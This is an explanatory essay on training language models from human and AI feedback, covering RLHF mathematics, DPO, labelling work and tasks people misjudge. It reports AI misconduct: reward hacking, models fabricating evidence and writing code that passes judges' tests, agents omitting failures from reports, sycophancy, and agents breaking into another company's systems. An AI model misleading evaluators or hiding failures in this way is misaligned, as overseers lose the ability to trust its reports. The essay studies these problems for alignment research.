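# Automating the feedback that aligns language models, and the tasks people cannot reliably judge

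## How models learn from human judgements, and where the labour goes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to instil qualities that are hard to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and a suitable tone. Much of the feedback has come from paid workers who read several answers to the same request and mark which is best. Developers now also use feedback from other language models (AI feedback) and from automatic checks, such as running unit tests or comparing answers with known solutions (verifiable rewards). Researchers disagree about how far these substitutes can align a model, that is, make it act as its developers and users intend.

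### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large base model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with web-page fragments about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and other topics. A model with further training gave a two-sentence answer and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

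*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the requests a user types in), and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those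 of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The recipe relies on comparisons because people can give them more easily than they can write example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is no single correct polite or creative response for a model to copy, but that a person can often tell which of two responses is more polite or creative.

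A comparison is not yet a number, and the last step of the recipe needs one. Developers usually get it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

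Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so choosing B leads to a larger correction.

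With a scoring function in hand, a developer could simply push the average score as high as it will go. Liu and colleagues explain why nobody should: the language model may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting. Developers maximise the average, over prompts x and the answers y that the model gives to them, of

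r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) If β is 0.1 and an answer has gone from one chance in a thousand to one in ten, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the move costs 0.46 points of score.

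*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates a known result that shows how much depends on β. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Consider again the answers with scores 2 and 1, assuming they are the only two and were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the best model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. A light penalty therefore makes an answer with a one-point lead nearly certain, even when the reward model gave it that lead by mistake.

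Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object itself, and the viewers could not tell the difference. In such a case the reward model may reproduce the human labels perfectly, but the labels record approval, which the model being trained can gain in ways that have little to do with the task.

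Rafailov and colleagues also used the result about the best possible model to shorten the procedure. The result gives the best model in terms of the scores, so it can be rearranged to give the scores in terms of the model. The implied score of an answer is β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss for labelled pairs. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and by Lambert's account it spread through openly published work from late 2023. It saves a good deal of engineering because it needs no separate reward model and no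 fresh answers during training, but someone or something must still mark the better answer in every pair.

### The reward model is already automation

InstructGPT, a landmark in training with human feedback, used no human scores in its last stage of training. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings, and 31,000 for the final optimisation, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters did all the scoring. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. A limited number of human labels can stand in for judgements of millions of outputs, because scoring each new answer with a reward model takes no more work than scoring the first.

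The fuller version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a test of how well reward models stand in for human labellers. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but a reward model seems to have predicted an unfamiliar labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have. The test measures only agreement, and a reward model that predicts labellers faithfully will also reproduce the mistakes they share.

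Nobody in this dispute proposes going back to having a person read every output. AI feedback also automates an earlier step by having a language model supply the labels from which the reward model learns.

### What the people do

For InstructGPT, contractors wrote some of the prompts as well as the example answers, usually called demonstrations. Models now do much of this writing. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, reports that a stronger model now produces better demonstrations than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers still pay people to write prompts, which determine the range of topics a model trains on, and to create tasks at the edge of what models can do. Writing everyday prompts is routine, but these harder tasks need experts, since a person who cannot solve a problem can seldom write a good one or supply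 its answer.

Comparing answers is the most repetitive part of the work, but it still takes training. OpenAI screened its labellers, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Comparisons in mathematics and programming need people who know the subject, and buyers have to reserve them weeks ahead. A vendor typically delivers the labels in weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks, and Lambert expects developers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones for poor quality.

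The form of the question also affects the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators both to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and to pick the better of two, and the two methods gave different verdicts on 58% of pairs. The disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests, because a pair with equal ratings counts as a mismatch whenever the direct comparison produces a winner, and the mismatches fell mostly on answers that annotators thought close. Still, routine labels are noisy, and a developer needs many of them. When comparing answers directly, an annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit where just one side had called a tie.

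Other people red-team the model, which means they try to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour before the public does. Repeating known attacks with small variations is routine, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of the rest takes judgement. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation that might bring them out, and how to interpret what the model did. Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's work on a task, also mixes routine work with judgement. There is a lot to read and most of it is dull, but deciding whether an odd step was an accident, a misunderstanding or a cheat can take someone who knows both the task and the model.

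Writing rubrics is the smallest job by volume. A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an output. Rafailov and colleagues mention rubrics as the only human contribution to some methods in which a language model does the labelling. Writing one requires expertise more than stamina, because a badly written criterion can spoil every label that depends on it, rather than just one as a careless comparison does.

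### Too much to judge, or too hard to judge

People often conflate two arguments for automating this work. One is that people could judge the outputs correctly, but there are too many of them, labellers tire, and payment by the item rewards haste. Casper and colleagues class the resulting mistakes as tractable, because better methods can reduce them without replacing human feedback.

The other argument is that some outputs are so difficult that people would misjudge them however much time they had. Casper and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of the method, and cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They admit that the line between fundamental and other limits is not sharp. For example, a reader could in principle find some flaws, but only after weeks of research that no one will fund.

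Suppose each of three labellers independently has a 70% chance of judging a pair correctly. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time, and more votes would raise that figure further. If a persuasive flaw lowers each labeller's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and more votes would lower the figure further.

The two arguments also call for different tests of an AI judge. If the problem is the volume of labels needed, a developer can compare the judge with a sample of careful human labels, and close agreement suggests that it works well. Agreement proves little when the task is too difficult for people to judge reliably, because a judge that matched them perfectly would also match their errors. The developer then needs another source of truth, such as a known answer, a better-qualified expert or the eventual outcome. So a finding that an AI judge agrees with paid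 workers as often as they agree with each other supports the argument from volume but has no bearing on the argument from difficulty.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute adopt the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as adding up a restaurant bill, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Their example is recognising the objects in a picture. This is fuzzy because nobody can state a complete rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, given minibuses, toy buses and buses half hidden behind a lorry, but it is easy to judge because nearly anyone can tell whether a given photograph has a bus in it. They also consider ordinary writing fuzzy but easy to judge, and think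 that models write well partly because people could give them reliable feedback on it.

A hard-to-supervise task is one where human judgement of the output is systematically wrong, not just slow or noisy. For example, savers choosing between retirement plans might reliably prefer the adviser with the more confident forecast, and decades would pass before anyone could check it. Bowkis and colleagues take their example from physics, where most nineteenth-century physicists accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, despite the lack of evidence for it. Experiment and new theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in much alignment work it isn't safe to wait for that kind of correction, because the mistake might be releasing a dangerous system.

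A task is fuzzy when the standard of success is unclear, and hard to supervise when people cannot reliably apply the standard. A task with a clear standard can still be hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues note that models produce compelling but false mathematical proofs, though a program that checks proofs line by line can determine whether they are correct. The difficulty of supervision also depends on who is judging, since a specialist may easily judge a task that misleads a layperson. The difficult cases are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, such as deciding how far a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. No automatic check exists for them, and training on human approval rewards whatever looks right to the reviewer, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.

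Researchers hold three views on who should supply the feedback. Some would let AI judges and automatic checks provide most of it, with people setting the criteria and auditing samples. Others would keep people as the judges and give them AI help, such as critiques of an answer or a debate between two models. Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, presented AI-assisted human feedback in March 2022 as a way to scale alignment techniques to hard tasks. Still others warn against relying on automated feedback at all for the tasks that matter most, because its errors may be correlated and hard to detect. The three groups disagree about what human labels provide that AI labels do not, whether AI judges make the same mistakes as people, and whether training on tasks with automatic checks carries over to tasks without them.

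## Tasks on which people misjudge model outputs

People misjudge the outputs of language models for several reasons. An output may be too long to check in the time available, or require knowledge that the judge lacks. A judge may see a report of some work but not the work itself. Some outputs persuade or flatter, some have consequences that appear only later, and some belong to fields where experts share no standard. Many tasks combine two or three of these problems. Extra reviewers help with only some of them, so it matters which ones a task has.

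### Length and time pressure

People who judge outputs in a hurry look at what is quick to check, so a model trained on their approval may improve only in those respects. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's outputs better or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could check whether people judged each output correctly.

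The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept two choices for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had a model pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's unit tests, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and one was derived from Llama 2 and the other from DeepSeek-Coder.

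The researchers first trained the models to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a stand-in for human approval. For reading, they tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. The researchers instead watched how programmers checked code in a pilot study and wrote a matching rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests. The rule agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

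The researchers then sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had people judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per item, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The judges did not know which version they were seeing, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

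| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

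Correctness barely changed in any of the three conditions. The readers were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. In the condition whose reward model was trained on careful, untimed judgements, they ended up wrong more than half the time.

The judges put at least as much effort into the later version. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later one and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the condition, made more errors on the later version, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Those models were right more often and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that training on approval caused the problem.

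The judges' comments show how the outputs misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the earlier version gave a vague argument about publishers' costs, while the later one supported the same wrong answer with invented quotations full of figures, and a judge agreed because of the statistics. The later version also quoted real sentences selectively, which caused trouble even for readers who went back to the passage. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, an error that is easy to spot. The later version's mistakes tended to be subtle confusions of cause and effect.

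In programming, wrong programs from the later version could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although those tests were not used in training. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, only the later version's passed every test the judge tried, even though it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on testing instead of following the code. They also contained fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

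The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes an ordinary reader around 15 minutes, so someone with three minutes could read perhaps a fifth of it. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can do this task. The experiment mainly shows what happens when they have too much to judge. Adding more readers with three minutes each would not have solved the problem. A developer would need to collect fewer judgements and allow more time for each, and even then people would misjudge some tasks, such as the model-written summaries that Casper and colleagues discuss.

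The models were also small, even for 2024. Current models get many more such questions right, so there are fewer errors for people to miss, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Wen and colleagues could not test that, and they did not vary the skill of the judges.

Another objection is that the training signals may not have captured how well the models did the work. The programming rule used only the two simplest tests, so it gave no credit for handling hard cases. The researchers chose it to mimic hurried people, but a developer with 34 tests available would use them all. In the reading task, the average passage was longer than the 4,096 tokens Llama 2 normally takes in at a time. If the model or its reward model worked from a shortened passage, it would often have lacked the evidence for the right answer, and training could mainly have improved persuasiveness. However, correctness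 rose when the researchers trained on it directly, so the models had some room to improve at the tasks themselves.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with larger models or unhurried judges. The nearest later result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as in the earlier experiment, but this comparison did not measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

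Time pressure also affects people who review code as part of their ordinary jobs. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before they go in). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

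The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI review bots went from covering about 19% of changes to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

This is clearly a case of reviewers having too much to judge. When people did review AI-written changes, they wrote slightly more comments than on other changes of the same size, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, so there is little sign that reviewers were less careful with them. Quality did not visibly drop either. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new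 feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, defects that take a long time to appear, and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which itself decided which changes to label as AI-written.

### Missing expertise

A judge who cannot follow an argument has to rely on something else, such as how well it reads. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes how peer reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm while good prose was hard to write. Language models now produce competent academic writing on demand, so Kostakos argues that reviewers should mostly disregard the prose. This is an opinion piece without measurements, but mathematicians ran into the problem on a large scale in the same month.

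On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of well-known conjectures in computer science and algebra. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the results.

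OpenAI's manuscripts have been only partly checked. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on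 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the faults in an internal audit.

Three of the 722 were withdrawn, but no one knows the true error rate because people had not read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half.

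A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct, because the computer checks only the formal version. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result may well be true, but no computer has checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

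The same gap appeared again in December, when OpenAI released six manuscripts, totaling about 465 pages, on a long-standing problem about four-dimensional shapes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that the accompanying Lean proof covers only the central claim and uses a different argument from the papers. No independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the papers at that point.

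The mathematics release is too large for people to judge, and parts of it are too hard to judge. An expert with enough time could check many of the proofs, and careful reading can catch mistakes such as sign errors. But few people are qualified to check any one manuscript, and hundreds arrived at once. Some are so badly written that specialists cannot follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. An expert might therefore reject a correct proof because it is badly written. Less qualified readers might also accept a wrong proof if it reads well.

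Non-specialists also struggle to tell whether a result matches its description. In October OpenAI announced work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a severe critic of the project, disputes the company's claim that part of the work completes the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. The critic objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. This is one hostile expert's opinion, formed after only looking through the material. But a physicist would notice immediately whether a Higgs field was missing, while most other readers would never think to check.

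### Hidden information

Judges with enough time and knowledge can still be wrong if they see only part of what happened. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands or using websites, often finish with a written report, and judges may rate that report without checking the work it describes.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks. If it reports its failures, a reviewer approves 80% of the reports. If it leaves them out, all the reports look alike, and a reviewer who knows the success rate does best by approving every one, since approval is right 80% of the time. The agent's approval rises from 80% to 100% although its work is no better, and training on approval makes such omissions more likely. The reviewer has reasoned correctly, so more time with the report or more reviewers would not help. The robotic hand that blocked its viewers' line of sight gained approval in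 a similar way.

Mathematicians judging OpenAI's release had a milder form of this problem. They could see the results OpenAI chose to publish, but not the failed attempts or the prompts. Infobae reports that Sutherland has called on the company to publish the unsolved problems too. A record of the failures would help outsiders estimate how often the model produces an argument that looks finished but is wrong.

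Showing the judge everything removes the blind spot but often leaves too much to read. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on a test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. No one could read the whole record in time to label it, so a reviewer must sample it, search it or have a model summarise it. With a summary, the reviewer is again judging a report instead of the full record.

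### Persuasion and flattery

A model's output can also persuade the person judging it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models were more persuasive than every group of people, including members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers. They were also more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.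 In the fourth experiment, an AI model increased donations to a children's charity by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

For training models on human ratings, the participants' sense of what was true matters more than who won. Afterwards, they rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". Their ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

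The number of claims explains much of the effect. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. When the researchers held an AI model to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A listener could look up any one of the claims, but hardly 37 in a quarter of an hour. Accuracy is too hard to judge during such a conversation, and a second listener would have the same difficulty. For a fact-checker with the transcript, the problem is closer to having too many claims to check.

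Two features of the experiments weaken the comparison with ordinary feedback. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas developers usually ask for helpful answers. The participants were also there to discuss politics, not to check facts, so a paid labeller with a search engine might do better. Wen and colleagues partly address both points, since their models became more convincing without being told to persuade, and their judges earned more for correct verdicts.

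On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

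Before the launch, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. The company relied on the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

This was an unusually clear case of a task that was too hard to judge, because labels were plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users who liked a flattering answer accurately reported that they did, so more ratings would only have measured the same reaction more precisely. Experienced testers, who looked at the model's behaviour over many conversations, came closer to seeing the fault than users, who rated one answer at a time.

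### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outputs depend on facts that do not exist yet, so no one can judge them well at the time. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person encouraged to leave a job may press the thumbs-up button that evening and regret the decision a year later, but only the rating enters the training data.

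Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much an immediate reading can differ from a later one by surveying participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A developer who scored the AI conversations by their immediate effect on opinion would have overstated the lasting effect almost sevenfold. This result is about opinions, and the gap between first impression and eventual outcome may be smaller or larger for medical, financial or technical advice.

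Some effects of a software change appear quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a change that broke something could lead to a reversal or a fix within days, and the researchers looked for fixes within 7 and 14 days. But a reviewer can't wait three years to see whether the code is easy to change before approving it. Such tasks are too hard to judge because even better reviewers, and more of them, would still have to guess. The real outcome is an excellent label, but it often comes too late to train the model that gave the advice, and in some cases letting it happen would be too dangerous.

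### No agreed standard

In the cases so far, the judge gets a fact wrong, even if that fact is hidden or lies in the future. For some outputs, though, competent judges look for different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals with the help of 45 expert scientists. When the researchers compared two human reviewers of the same paper, only 3.4% of their criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper.

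The figure can be this low even if the reviewers did not contradict each other, because a long paper has many weak points and two reviewers who list different ones may both be right. Journals use several reviewers partly for that reason. But the low figure does mean that a single review is a poor guide to what another expert would have written. A model trained on one person's reviews would learn that person's priorities along with any general sense of quality. More reviewers would give a fuller list of faults but would not settle how much each fault should count.

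OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts show that one aspect of a task can have a clear standard while another has none. A proof is correct or it is not, but its value also depends on whether the question was interesting and whether anyone can build on the method. Bauerschmidt called some of the manuscripts AI slop, while the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said that the day of their publication marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Proving every result in Lean would not settle that disagreement.

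Judging research, including the alignment research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, is like this throughout. Someone has to decide whether an experiment was worth running, whether its result is surprising, and whether the conclusion goes too far. The reviewer figures are weaker evidence than the other experiments in one respect, because they show that experts disagree but, without an accepted answer, can't show how often they are wrong. Calling these tasks too hard to judge may therefore be misleading, since part of the difficulty is that people have not agreed on what a good judgement would be.

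| Task | Why people fail | Automatic signal | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a long document | Too little time to read it; invented or selective evidence looks convincing | Known answers, where someone has prepared them | Good for hurried readers and small models: a controlled experiment by Wen and colleagues, apparently never repeated |
| Writing programs and changing code | Judges run a few simple tests; reviewers have more changes than they can read | Unit tests; reversals and later fixes | Good for misjudged programs, from the same experiment; one company for overload, from He and colleagues |
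| Proving new mathematical results | Few people have the expertise; some proofs are unreadable even to them | Proof checkers such as Lean, if the formal proof matches the written one | Good that errors got through; the error rate is unknown because most of the work is unchecked |
| Agent work that people see only as a report | Failures can be missing from the report | Logs and tests of the finished work | Mostly argument, with a demonstration by a robotic hand |
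| Persuasive conversation | Claims come too fast to check, and false ones feel as informative as true ones | Fact-checking of single claims | Strong for persuasion itself: four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues; weaker for paid labelling |
| Personal advice | People approve of answers that please them | Tests for sycophancy, which cover only the forms their designers expect | One well-documented episode, known mainly from OpenAI's own account |
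| Advice with delayed results | The rating comes before the outcome | The outcome itself, often too late for training | Indirect: persuasion faded over months, but other kinds of advice may differ |
| Judging the value of research | Experts look for different things | None | Limited: reviewers rarely raise the same points, which shows variety more than error |

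## The case for letting models do the labelling

Many of the failures described above happen because people have too little time to read or check what they are judging. A language model can read a long passage in seconds and doesn't tire after reading a thousand. Supporters of AI feedback add that it is cheap, applies one standard to every answer and spares workers from reading abusive or disturbing text. They also expect it to improve as models do.

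Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, argue that human labelling cannot keep up with better models. Labels that teach a strong model anything have to come from increasingly expensive people, and eventually people can no longer tell which of two answers is better. Their survey sorts the automatic substitutes by where the signal comes from:

- Assumptions about how models behave, for example that an answer a model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right.
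- Imitation, where one model trains on the outputs of another.
- Feedback from other models, which can take the form of scores, verdicts or written criticism.
- Feedback from the environment, such as software tools or public opinion.

Supporters of AI feedback rely mostly on the third source and on models judging their own work, which the survey places under the first. Such a system can run with little routine labour. *AutoAlign* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that writes the prompts, constructs the training signal and trains the model from a single command.

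### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the judge should choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

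In the first of the method's two stages, the researchers took a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and trained a base model to imitate the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

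The second stage used a model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model read the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They combined the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons, 57% of the total, with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

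In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose between answers. This improved its judgement but pushed the probabilities it assigned close to 0% or 100%. The researchers restricted them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the model trained on this feedback learned to give extreme responses.

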